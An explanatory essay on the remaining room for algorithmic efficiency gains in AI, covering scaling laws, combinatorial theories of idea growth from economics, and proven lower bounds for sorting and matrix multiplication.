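# How much can AI algorithms still improve? Hard limits on efficiency and the open-ended supply of ideas

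## What does it mean for an algorithm to have room to improve?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is progress that comes from better methods rather than from more or faster computers. A better method lets the same machine produce an equally good model with less computation, or a better model with the same amount. How much of this progress remains is disputed. New research ideas are largely combinations of earlier ones, and the supply of combinations seems endless. But any program needs some computation to do a given job, so the possible savings on that job have a limit.

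Whether those two claims conflict depends on what "improve" means for AI systems. Much of the argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers (billions of them in large models) that start out random. During training, a program runs the model on a large amount of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Over a whole corpus, these small corrections produce a usable model. Developers call this stage pre-training. They usually then train the model further on worked examples and on problems with graded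 answers, which they call post-training.

The penalty for a single prediction is its surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The surprise is zero for a token given probability 1, one bit for a probability of one half, and ten bits for one in 1,024. The loss is the average surprise over text outside the training set, so a lower loss means better predictions. It is measured in bits or, with natural logarithms, in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

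Every token has to pass through the model, so the computation for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. This computation is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Large training runs take so many FLOPs that people count them in powers of ten. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, so six OOMs are a factor of a million.

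A scaling law relates the loss to these quantities. To find one, researchers train a family of models of different sizes with the same method, plot the loss of each against its size, data or computation, and fit a curve. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, E and the two exponents are constants that the researchers fit to their experiments. More parameters shrink the second term and more text shrinks the third; the exponents set how fast. What remains when N and D grow without end is E, an estimate of the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because the text itself is unpredictable.

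Such a curve summarises experiments with one method. It is not a theorem, and another method may have a different curve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits statistical models to data on past systems, distinguishes progress that changes the exponents from progress that does not. If the exponents change, the saving grows or shrinks as models get larger.

### Task, target and machine

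A claim about efficiency has to specify a task, a target result and a machine. The task might be to predict the next token of English web pages after training from scratch on other web pages. Its definition includes the data that the learner may use. The target result is the score to reach, such as a loss of 2.5 nats or 90% on an exam. The machine is a fixed set of chips, so that gains from cheaper or faster chips are not counted as improvements in the algorithm.

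Textbook algorithms can often be compared without setting a performance target. Every correct sorting program gives the same answer, so it is enough to compare how the number of steps grows with the length of the list. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain that this is impractical for deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, because the solutions are only approximate and there is no equally clear measure of a problem's difficulty. They instead fix a level of performance and count the floating-point operations each method needs to reach it.

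Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish performance, a hard metric such as test-set loss, from capabilities, the real-world problems a model can solve. They argue that performance rises continuously, while capabilities may emerge abruptly. A tenfold reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore need not mean a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for a capability such as writing working code.

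Compute efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach the target; a gain of 10x means a tenth of the computation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this algorithmic efficiency and define it as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capabilities. Pilz and colleagues also call it algorithmic efficiency, and use "compute efficiency" for performance per dollar, which also depends on the price of chips. The computation needed to train a model also differs from the computation needed to run it, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects, with some justification, that people treat figures for the two as confirming each other.

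Sample efficiency is how few examples or tokens a learner needs. It can move separately from compute efficiency. A method that learns from half the text but does three times the work on each token has doubled its sample efficiency and needs 1.5 times the computation. Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers include a real case of the two drifting apart. The network GoogLeNet needed far fewer passes over the training images than the older AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, but each pass cost more, so the saving in computation was smaller than the saving in passes. (Even passes are an imperfect measure here, since a second pass shows the network the same images again.)

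An invented example makes the bookkeeping concrete. Suppose an old and a new method train on text whose irreducible loss is 1.5 nats, and need the following amounts of computation:

| Target loss | Old method | New method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 nats | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10x |
| 2.2 nats | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100x |
| 2.0 nats | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 1,000x |

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain over a chosen baseline. A run of 10²² FLOP with the new method reaches a loss of 2.2. The old method would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the run's effective compute relative to the old method is 10²⁴ FLOP. At a loss of 2.5, the measured gain is 10 instead of 100, and applying that figure to this run would give 10²³ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 10.

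The gain in this example is scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the computation used for training. A scale-independent gain would be the same factor in every row. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one experiment at one size is enough to measure a scale-independent gain, while a scale-dependent one requires tests at many sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that when gains depend on scale, the apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. An efficiency figure is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its baseline and scale.

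Another problem with effective compute is that it usually describes an experiment nobody ran. Hernandez and Brown, for example, ask how much computation it would have taken to scale up 2012 models to 2018 abilities, allowing more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, researchers usually estimate this by fitting a scaling law to small models of the old type and extending the curve. The further they extend it beyond the data, the more the estimate depends on the curve's shape.

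### Room downward and room upward

An algorithm's room to improve downward is how much less computation it could use to reach the same result. Its room to improve upward is how much better a result it could reach with the same computation, measured by the extra computation today's methods would need to match that result. On a graph of performance against spending, Pilz and colleagues draw a better method as a curve shifted left and up. The leftward shift, which they call the "access effect", means that a known result can be reached on a smaller budget. The upward shift, which they call the "performance effect", means that any given budget produces a better result.

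Both shifts come from the same new curve, but a figure for one can be used for the other only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose the new method in the table is today's best, and the best methods anyone could ever find would reach a loss of 2.5 with 10¹⁷ FLOP and a loss of 2.0 with 10²² FLOP. Today's method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach 2.5, so room downward at that target is four OOMs. With a budget of 10²² FLOP, today's method reaches 2.2 and the best possible one reaches 2.0. Today's method would need 10²³ FLOP to reach 2.0, so room upward at that budget is one OOM.

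The mismatch can also run the other way, and it can be arbitrarily large. With the new method in the table, each hundredfold increase in computation halves the avoidable part of the loss, the part above 1.5. A loss of 2.0 takes 10²³ FLOP, 1.75 takes 10²⁵, and 1.625 takes 10²⁷, but no finite amount of computation reaches exactly 1.5. If a future method could come very close to 1.5 with modest computation, there would therefore be room for many OOMs of improvement, even though the loss had only a few tenths of a nat left to fall. Hernandez and Brown warn that such comparisons sometimes yield "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning", and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against computation.

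An algorithm can keep becoming more efficient even when its capabilities have little room to improve. Pilz and colleagues note that programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Hardly any accuracy is left to gain, but programs could still reach the same accuracy with less compute. In the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency can likewise go on accelerating while capabilities do not, for example if capabilities have a hard ceiling.

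The distinction matters in practice for distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, observes that distillation reaches an existing capability with much less computation but does not let a developer with the largest budget go beyond the best existing model. Part of the apparent saving arises because analysts typically count only the smaller model's training and leave out the larger model's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post separates "catch-up" progress, the reduction in computation needed to match a level that some model has already reached, from progress at the frontier, and gives reasons why either might be faster.

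### Four things that people call limits

Arguments about the end of algorithmic progress often appeal to a limit, and the word covers facts of very different kinds.

A proven lower bound shows that no method of a given kind can solve a problem with less than a certain amount of time, data or memory. For example, any method for finding the largest number in an unsorted list of a million entries must look at every entry, because any entry it skips might be the largest. No future algorithm can avoid this. But a lower bound limits improvement only on the exact problem it was proven for. If the list is already sorted from smallest to largest, the proof no longer applies, and looking at the last entry is enough.

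An entropy floor is a limit on loss set by the data. If a text records the tosses of a fair coin, no model can average less than one bit of surprise per toss, whatever its size or design. Ordinary text mixes predictable and unpredictable parts, and its floor is the irreducible loss. In the invented example, the floor rules out a loss of 1.4 but doesn't determine how efficiently a model could reach 1.6. The floor also depends on the body of text and the amount of preceding context, since a token that looks random after one sentence may be obvious after ten pages. The constant E in a scaling law is only an estimate of the floor, and the true floor may be lower than the level at which the loss of one family of models appears to flatten out.

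A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform per second. Real programs run slower than this, partly because the chip spends time waiting for data. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a kernel, the low-level routine that carries out a calculation on the chip, runs at 50% efficiency, it can only improve by a factor of two. This ceiling limits how fast the chip performs operations, but not how many the job requires. A method that needs a tenth of the operations finishes in a tenth of the time even if the kernels get no better. Chips also have physical limits, such as Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) rightly counts these separately from the limits of software.

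An existence proof is a working system that shows a level of efficiency is attainable. The usual example is the human brain, which Forethought's essay says "is not the physical limit of training efficiency". If such a system really does the same task as today's method, it guarantees a minimum amount of room to improve but sets no maximum. A lower bound on the compute required sets that maximum. If today's method needs 10²¹ FLOP, a working system does the same job with 10¹⁹, and a proof rules out anything under 10¹⁵, then the compute needed can fall by at least two orders of magnitude and at most six.

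## Does an endless supply of combinations mean endless gains in efficiency?

The argument that good ideas need never run out comes from growth economics. Economists wanted to explain how living standards could keep rising with finite raw materials, and some pointed to the huge number of ways to combine things. The argument suits AI research, where a new training method is often a new mixture of known techniques. But a vast number of possible methods doesn't guarantee that any of them is much better than today's.

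### How fast combinations multiply

The economist Paul Romer compares ideas to recipes. In *Compound Rates of Growth*, his encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he argues that economies grow by finding better recipes rather than by cooking more of the same. He thinks people underestimate how many recipes remain because possibilities multiply instead of adding up. Romer's *The Deep Structure of Economic Growth* gives the technical term for this, "combinatorial explosion".

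Romer's best-known illustration is a children's chemistry set. He observed in 1993 that its ingredients allow more distinct combinations than there are atoms in the universe, as Jones reports in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). Even if a recipe lists only which ingredients go in, each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes, because each existing recipe can be made with or without it. Ten ingredients allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow just over a million.

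In the encyclopedia entry, Romer takes an example from chemistry, where laboratories mix four elements and see what comes out. He counts about 94 million ways to choose four elements from a hundred and about 3,500 sets of proportions, which makes 330 billion recipes. At a thousand tests a day, trying them all would take nearly a million years. But this counts each recipe 24 times, once for each order in which the four elements can be listed, so the correct figures are about 14 billion recipes and just under 40,000 years. The error barely weakens his argument, because he also leaves out temperature, pressure and mixtures of more than four elements. Chemists working this way found that a mixture of copper, yttrium, barium and oxygen superconducts at far higher temperatures than anyone had thought possible.

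If the order of steps matters, the number of possibilities grows even faster. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, points out that twenty steps have about 10¹⁸ possible orders. Someone trying one every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them by now.

New ideas also become ingredients for later ones. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman coined the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Each step brings others within reach, so exploring the adjacent possible can enlarge it. Jones gives the example of the smartphone, which nobody could have invented before telephones, radio and semiconductors.

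Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built this feedback into a model of economic growth. He compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get new ones. Suppose the station starts with four varieties, which allow six crosses, and every cross gives a useful new variety. The station then has ten varieties and 39 crosses it hasn't tried. After one more round it has 49 varieties and well over a thousand possible crosses. It will run out of land and staff long before it runs out of crosses to try. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to process them. Jones finds this slightly disappointing, because the combinations inspired the model but play almost no formal role in setting its growth rate.

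### Chicken ice cream

The standard objection comes from the economist George Akerlof. In Jones's version of the story, Akerlof heard one of these calculations and supposedly replied, "Yes, but how many of them are like chicken ice cream?" A million recipes are no use if they all taste terrible. The value of having more recipes depends on the upper tail of their distribution, which describes how rare the very good ones are.

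Samuel Kortum's 1997 paper, as Jones describes it, models each idea as a random draw from a probability distribution of productivities. Producers use only the best idea found so far, so productivity rises only when someone draws a better one. Kortum found that steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing number of draws and a distribution that is Pareto, at least in its upper tail. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's productivity exceeds x is x^−β, where β is a positive constant. Doubling x therefore always divides that chance by the same factor, however high x already is.

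Jones thought this was a strong assumption, and Kortum's model also left out combinations. So he put the cookbook into Kortum's framework. Each recipe gets a productivity drawn independently from some distribution, and the number of recipes tested is K = 2^N, where N is the number of ingredients. He then proved a theorem about maxima to find out how good the best recipe is likely to be.

### The chance of beating the best so far

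Let Z be the best productivity among the K recipes tested, and let F̄(x) be the chance that a single new recipe exceeds x. The proof has four steps.

1. A single draw is at most x with probability 1 − F̄(x). Because the draws are independent, all K of them are at most x with probability (1 − F̄(x))^K. This is also the probability that Z is at most x.
2. Define M = K × F̄(Z), the number of recipes tested times the chance that the next one beats the best. M is random, because Z depends on luck.
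3. M is at least m exactly when F̄(Z) is at least m/K, which happens when Z is no higher than the value that a single draw exceeds with probability m/K. By the first step, the probability of this is (1 − m/K)^K.
4. As K grows, (1 − m/K)^K approaches e^−m.

M therefore approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1, even though Z keeps rising and F̄(Z) keeps falling. After K tries, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, though this depends on how lucky the earlier tries were. Jones compares this to weather records, where each of K days is equally likely to be the hottest if their temperatures are independent draws.

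The result holds for any continuous distribution whose tail falls steadily, because F̄ converts each productivity into a rank, such as "in the top 1%", and ranks behave the same way whatever the productivities are. Converting a rank back into a productivity requires knowing the shape of the tail. The best of a thousand recipes is roughly a one-in-a-thousand recipe, but how productive that recipe is differs enormously between distributions.

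### What a million recipes can buy

The table applies the theorem to five distributions. The figures are averages, except in the Pareto row, which gives medians because that distribution has no finite average. The last column shows what happens if the number of ingredients N grows exponentially at rate g.

| Distribution of productivity | Best of 2¹⁰ recipes | Best of 2²⁰ recipes | Long-run growth of the best |
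|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | None: it stalls just below 1 |
| Gompertz (β = 1) | 2.1 | 2.7 | A fixed amount per year |
| Standard normal | 3.2 | 4.9 | Exponential, at rate g/2 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | Exponential, at rate g |
| Pareto with exponent 1 | 1,480 | 1.5 million | Faster than exponential |

In the exponential row, the chance of exceeding x is e^−x, so K × e^−Z stays around 1 and Z is close to the logarithm of K. With K = 2^N, Z is about 0.69 × N. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes but adds only about 0.69 to the best result. Still, if researchers increase the number of ingredients by 3% a year, the best result also grows by 3% a year.

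The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thinner tail, and the best draw rises only with the square root of N. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has a tail so thin that the best draw rises with the logarithm of N. Even combinatorial search then gives only steady additive gains. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, however, each new ingredient doubles the best result. In Kortum's model, that thick tail made up for slower growth in the number of draws, and combining it with 2^N draws makes growth explode.

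Jones's main finding is that growth doesn't need a Pareto tail. Thin-tailed distributions such as the normal and the exponential are enough if the number of draws grows combinatorially. A second theorem gives the exact condition in terms of the tail's elasticity, the percentage by which F̄(x) falls when x rises by 1%. This elasticity is constant for a Pareto distribution. For combinatorial search to produce steady exponential growth, the elasticity must eventually rise like a power of x, say x^α, and the growth rate is then g/α.

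Jones notes that his theorem about maxima covers bounded distributions, such as the uniform. His condition for lasting growth applies to unbounded ones. This difference matters a great deal for algorithms. Jones has shown which unbounded distributions can sustain growth, but not whether the distribution for any particular problem is unbounded.

If there is a maximum, having more ideas to test means approaching it sooner. In the uniform case, the average gap between the best recipe and the maximum is about 1/K after K recipes have been tested, so the gap shrinks as fast as the number of tested recipes grows. Researchers who test one recipe a day need nearly three years to shrink the gap to a thousandth. If they can test every combination of their ingredients, ten ingredients are enough to do the same, and twenty shrink the gap to a millionth.

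### Counting discoveries

Jones has some evidence on which tail the real economy faces. The chance that a new recipe beats all K earlier ones is about 1/K, so the number of records per year is the number of recipes tested that year divided by K. This number is constant in Kortum's model but grows exponentially in the combinatorial model with thin tails, because each discovery is a small improvement and the economy needs more and more of them to keep growing at the same rate.

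Kortum noted that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a constant flow. By 2019 the number was 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. The number of "breakthrough" patents, which other economists identified from patent texts, rose unevenly over the twentieth century, but by more than twentyfold overall. The number of academic publications grew five- to ninefold after 1970. Jones acknowledges that changes in patent law make the counts hard to compare over time, but he considers them more consistent with thin tails than with Kortum's model.

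This evidence cannot settle whether productivity has a maximum. The chance of a record is about 1/K for a bounded distribution too, so each new ingredient adds about 0.69 records on average whether productivity can rise forever or has almost reached its ceiling. Jones can draw a conclusion about the tail only because he combines the counts with the economy's fairly steady growth. Similarly, a growing number of papers that each improve on the best previous training method would be compatible with a great deal of remaining room for improvement or with hardly any.

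The size of the improvements is more informative. With draws from an exponential distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best recipe stays the same however long the search goes on, while with draws from a uniform distribution it halves with every new ingredient. Measuring these sizes requires a fixed task, so the history of records in NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is useful evidence.

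### From productivity to computing cost

Jones writes about productivity in an economy, which has no obvious ceiling. The efficiency of an algorithm on a fixed task is the inverse of the resources it uses, which changes the analysis. The derivation below is not his, but it needs only his theorem and a line of algebra.

Let c be the computation a method needs to reach the target, as a fraction of what today's method needs. The efficiency gain is 1/c. If c cannot fall below some floor above zero, the gain has a maximum, and the search for better methods resembles the uniform row of the table. For example, if the floor is 1%, no combination of ideas can give more than a hundredfold gain.

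Suppose that costs are spread evenly between zero and today's level. The efficiency gain exceeds x when c is below 1/x, which has probability 1/x. This is the Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which has the fastest growth in the table. Treating each percentage point of cost between 0 and 100 as equally likely seems ordinary, but it implies a very strong assumption about efficiency. More generally, if the chance of a cost below c shrinks like c^β near zero, efficiency has a Pareto tail with exponent β.

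There is also a possibility between these extremes. If recipes' efficiency relative to today's method follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, it has no upper limit, but very efficient recipes are extremely rare. About one recipe in 22,000 is more than 10 times as efficient as today's method, and about one in 485 million is more than 20 times as efficient.

A floor on costs is hard to detect while costs are still far above it. The next table shows the average cost of the best recipe when costs are spread evenly down to zero and down to a floor of 1%.

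| Ingredients | Recipes | Best cost with no floor | Best cost with a floor at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 12% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

After three ingredients, the two cases are indistinguishable. After ten, the best method is about a thousand times as efficient as today's in one case and about ninety times in the other. Large early gains are therefore weak evidence that a floor is far away, and no evidence that no floor exists.

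Every fixed task requires some minimum number of operations, even if only one, so efficiency can't grow exponentially forever, however many combinations there are. But today's training runs use so many operations that a minimum of one would leave room for more than twenty orders of magnitude of improvement, and an unbounded distribution might describe progress over that range very well. People who believe in endless ideas and people who believe in hard limits can therefore both be right about a given task for a long time. Their real disagreement is about how high the minimum is and how many methods come close to it.

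The density of methods near the floor determines how the end would come. If costs are spread evenly just above it, each new ingredient halves the remaining gap. If near-optimal methods are much rarer, so that the chance of landing within a small distance of the floor shrinks like the tenth power of that distance, each ingredient closes only about 7% of the gap. Progress in the second case would fade slowly, and researchers would go on finding worthwhile savings for a long time. (None of this limits progress that comes from taking on new tasks, which have floors of their own.)

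### Recipes that share ingredients

Two of the assumptions behind these numbers look doubtful for algorithms: that researchers can test every combination, and that the results are independent.

Adding a twentieth ingredient creates 524,288 new recipes. Jones asks whether researchers could evaluate so many and offers several answers. Perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, and people can reject a bad one, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance. Chess grandmasters face a rapidly growing number of lines of play, yet they often find the move that a computer prefers after searching billions of positions. In the simplest version of his model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant, so no researcher has to study more of them than before.

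The reply about chicken ice cream is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the productivity of each combination is independent of the others. To reject a recipe without trying it, a cook has to infer its quality from its ingredients. If productivities were independent, the failure of chicken ice cream would be no reason to doubt turkey ice cream, and the cook would have to make both. Chess grandmasters can also skip most moves only because similar positions call for similar play.

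Testing is also expensive in AI. A developer can reject some training methods on paper, but many have to be tried in a training run, and Forethought's point about scale-dependent gains means one run at one size may not be enough. If the number of recipes researchers can test grows only exponentially, not combinatorially, and the results follow an exponential distribution, then the best result rises by a fixed amount per year and its growth rate falls towards zero. Weitzman's limit on processing then determines how fast efficiency improves, long before any floor does.

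Jones leaves correlated draws to future research. He expects his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly, since one can then treat blocks of similar recipes as roughly independent. The size of the gains still depends on how alike the recipes are. If ten of the twenty ingredients make no difference, the million recipes have only 1,024 different outcomes. The best outcome is then about 7.5 instead of 14.4 in the exponential case, and about 1,500 instead of 1.5 million in the Pareto case.

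Similarity can also make the search much easier. If each of twenty training techniques cuts the cost of training by 10% whatever else is in the recipe, the best recipe includes all twenty and is about eight times as efficient as the one that uses none. Researchers need only twenty tests to find it, rather than one for each of the million possible combinations. But those combinations add no gains beyond those of the individual techniques, so once researchers have adopted all twenty, further progress has to come from a new technique.

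Real techniques presumably lie somewhere between these cases, with some that help everywhere and some that help only when combined with certain others. Correlation changes how many combinations are worth counting and how many need to be tested, but it doesn't change any lower limit on compute. If every method needs at least 1% of the compute used today, so does the best of a million similar methods.

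### Recombination and new ingredients

If combinations of old techniques eventually run out, progress will depend on new techniques. Jones cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three quarters in recent decades. Teng's *Innovation through Recombination* (2025), a job-market paper from Yale, examines whether such recombination crowds out new technologies or makes up for their scarcity.

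Teng studied 13,786 small-molecule anti-allergic drugs, mainly those that firms patented between 1990 and 2010. Such molecules contain functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body. An algorithm can identify these groups, which makes them measurable ingredients. Teng called a drug novel if it contained a functional group that was in no earlier drug in the data. He called it a recombination if it used only known groups, but in a mixture that was new to the firm. The remaining drugs reused a mixture that the firm already had.

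Over the two decades, the share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82%, while the share of novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%. The total stayed at roughly 650 new drugs a year because firms recombined old ingredients as new ones became rarer.

The definitions favour recombination somewhat, since a mixture counts as new even if a rival has already used it. When Teng required mixtures to be new to the whole market, the average share of recombinations fell from 79% to 65%. The database also covers the years before 1985 poorly, so a group used only in drugs it omits would look novel when it next appeared, which could exaggerate the fall in novelty.

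A steady 650 drugs a year could also hide a slowdown in progress if the average new drug matters less than it used to. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, Teng found that those with a new functional group drew a stronger stock-market response and more citations from later patents than recombinations did.

To estimate how much recombination contributes to growth, Teng fitted an economic model to these data. In the model, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. The long-run figure depends heavily on the model's setup, in which an ingredient new to one firm is increasingly likely to be known already to another as the pool of known ingredients expands. Subsidies for novelty raise growth strongly but temporarily, while subsidies for recombination raise it permanently. These results support the claim that a stock of old ingredients can keep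 an industry inventing for decades. But the industry produces a growing range of products, and nothing in the model corresponds to a fixed task whose resource requirements approach a minimum.

AI may change which combinations researchers try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how dissimilar the ideas they combine should be. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but brings a larger gain when it does. In the model, AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to combine more distant ideas. But AI also helps their competitors. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation displaces it, and a distant combination gives others more opportunities to do that. When AI speeds up everyone's research, firms may therefore find it safer to combine similar ideas.

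In the main simulation, firms try more distant combinations as AI performs more research tasks, up to about 80% of them, and then turn to closer ones. With other parameter values, this reversal starts at about 25%. Growth in knowledge continues for a while because more frequent small discoveries make up for the missing large ones, then slows once AI performs more than about 70% of tasks. The parameter values are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. The reversal also depends on the assumption that distant combinations open up more opportunities for rivals. Without it, more automation never leads firms to choose closer combinations.

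Evidence from actual research suggests that AI can pull scientists either towards crowded topics or into neglected ones. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew basic research towards proteins whose structure was previously unknown. The model itself doesn't show whether the gains must eventually end, because every success in it multiplies the stock of knowledge by a factor greater than one, however large that stock already is.

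## Which limits on computation can be proved?

How much an algorithm can still improve depends on the minimum computation its task requires. Mathematicians can prove this minimum for a few tasks. Most of these proofs apply only to one kind of method, or show how the minimum grows with the size of the input but not what it is at any particular size. Sorting is the easiest example to follow.

### Sorting by comparison

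Suppose a program must sort n different items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items could start in any of n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) orders. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. In the worst case, the program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, and 21 comparisons can distinguish only about 2.1 million, so every method needs at least 22. The Ford-Johnson algorithm never needs more than 22 for ten items. According to *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022), it is the best possible method for up to eleven items.

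Wells found by exhaustive computer search in 1965 that the best possible method for sorting twelve items needs 30 comparisons, as *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (2011) recounts. The counting argument gives only 29, because twelve items have about 479 million orders and 29 comparisons can distinguish 537 million. Twenty-nine would be enough only if every comparison could split the remaining orders almost evenly, which is impossible with twelve items. Nobody knew the answer for sixteen items until 2022, when *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* proved that they need 46 comparisons, also one more than the counting argument gives.

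Merge sort, a textbook method from the 1940s, sorts a million items with at most 18.95 million comparisons. A counting argument shows that any method that sorts by comparing items needs at least 18.49 million in the worst case. No future method of this kind can therefore improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 2.5%.

The proof assumes that the program gets information about the order only by comparing items. A program sorting a million exam marks between 0 and 100 can instead count how often each mark occurs and write the marks out in order, without comparing any two of them. The bound is also for the worst case. If a list of a million items is already in order, a program can confirm this by comparing each neighbouring pair, which takes 999,999 comparisons.

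Approximate answers can take even less computation. A program has to read every result to find the exact share of passes among a million exams, but a random sample of a thousand gives the share to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. All these ways around a proven limit remain available when training a language model, because the model only has to make good predictions on the kind of text people write, and the developer may use any operations the chip can perform.

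### Multiplying matrices

Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and the schoolbook method computes each as a sum of n products, so it needs n³ multiplications. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices needs at least eight multiplications, and instead discovered a method that uses seven.

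The trick also works when the four entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Applied at every level, it multiplies the work by seven instead of eight each time n doubles, so the number of operations grows like n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that any method's operation count can approach. It can't be below 2, because a method has to write out the n² entries of the product.

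Over the next five decades, researchers lowered the upper bound on ω to 2.371339, in *More Asymmetry Yields Faster Matrix Multiplication* (2024). Recent records all came from one family of techniques, which could not get below about 2.3078. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the bound to 2.371177 with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly edits and tests programs. In 2025, AlphaEvolve had already found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, while Strassen's method takes 49, according to *Strassen, minus one*.

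In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from polynomial multiplication, so the 2.3078 barrier did not apply to it. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) reworked the proof and showed that its ingredients cannot give a bound below 9/4. Like the 2.3078 barrier, this limit has been proved only for a set of techniques, so a different approach might still get below it.

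On 24 November, however, OpenAI claimed to have proved that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the 111-page argument works by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to compress certain networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than the minimum size established by a separate proof. OpenAI says it has formalised the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step. The formal version leaves out division, which the written theorem includes. By 30 November, Maier had found no report that anyone had independently run the check or that a specialist had publicly assessed the proof. The upper bound is better supported because human mathematicians have reproduced it.

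The claim includes a minimum for every matrix size. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns would take at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 1,024, the minimum would be about 2.97 million.

| Method or bound | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 1,074 million |
| Strassen's method at every level | 282 million |
| AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 method at every level | 255 million |
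| Minimum claimed by OpenAI | 3.0 million |
| Older minimum of about 2.5n² | 2.6 million |

If the proof is right, nobody can improve on AlphaEvolve's count at this size by more than a factor of 86. The older minimum, which Maier credits to Markus Bläser, already ruled out an improvement by a factor of 100. The proof would therefore settle a fifty-year-old question about very large matrices but hardly change what is known about ordinary ones. For matrices with fewer than 625 rows, the older minimum is the stronger of the two.

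The best upper bounds are no more useful in practice. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) turns OpenAI's October proof into an explicit algorithm but calls it "galactic", because the constant factors in its running time are enormous. If its constant were a trillion times that of Strassen's algorithm, for instance, it would be faster only for matrices with more than 10²¹ rows.

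Organising the work better has produced much larger practical gains. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a test on two matrices with a thousand rows each, in which a simple Python program took over two minutes and a standard numerical library took 40 milliseconds, making the library more than 3,000 times faster. The gain came partly from a faster programming language and largely from better algorithms. But the chip's peak speed soon limits gains of this type.

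Even a correct minimum applies only to exact products of arbitrary matrices. If one of the two matrices is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, about a million multiplications are enough, which is a third of the minimum in the table. Developers can also design networks that use such matrices or need fewer multiplications of any kind. The theorem would therefore set a minimum amount of computation for one step in today's training methods, but not for training as a whole.

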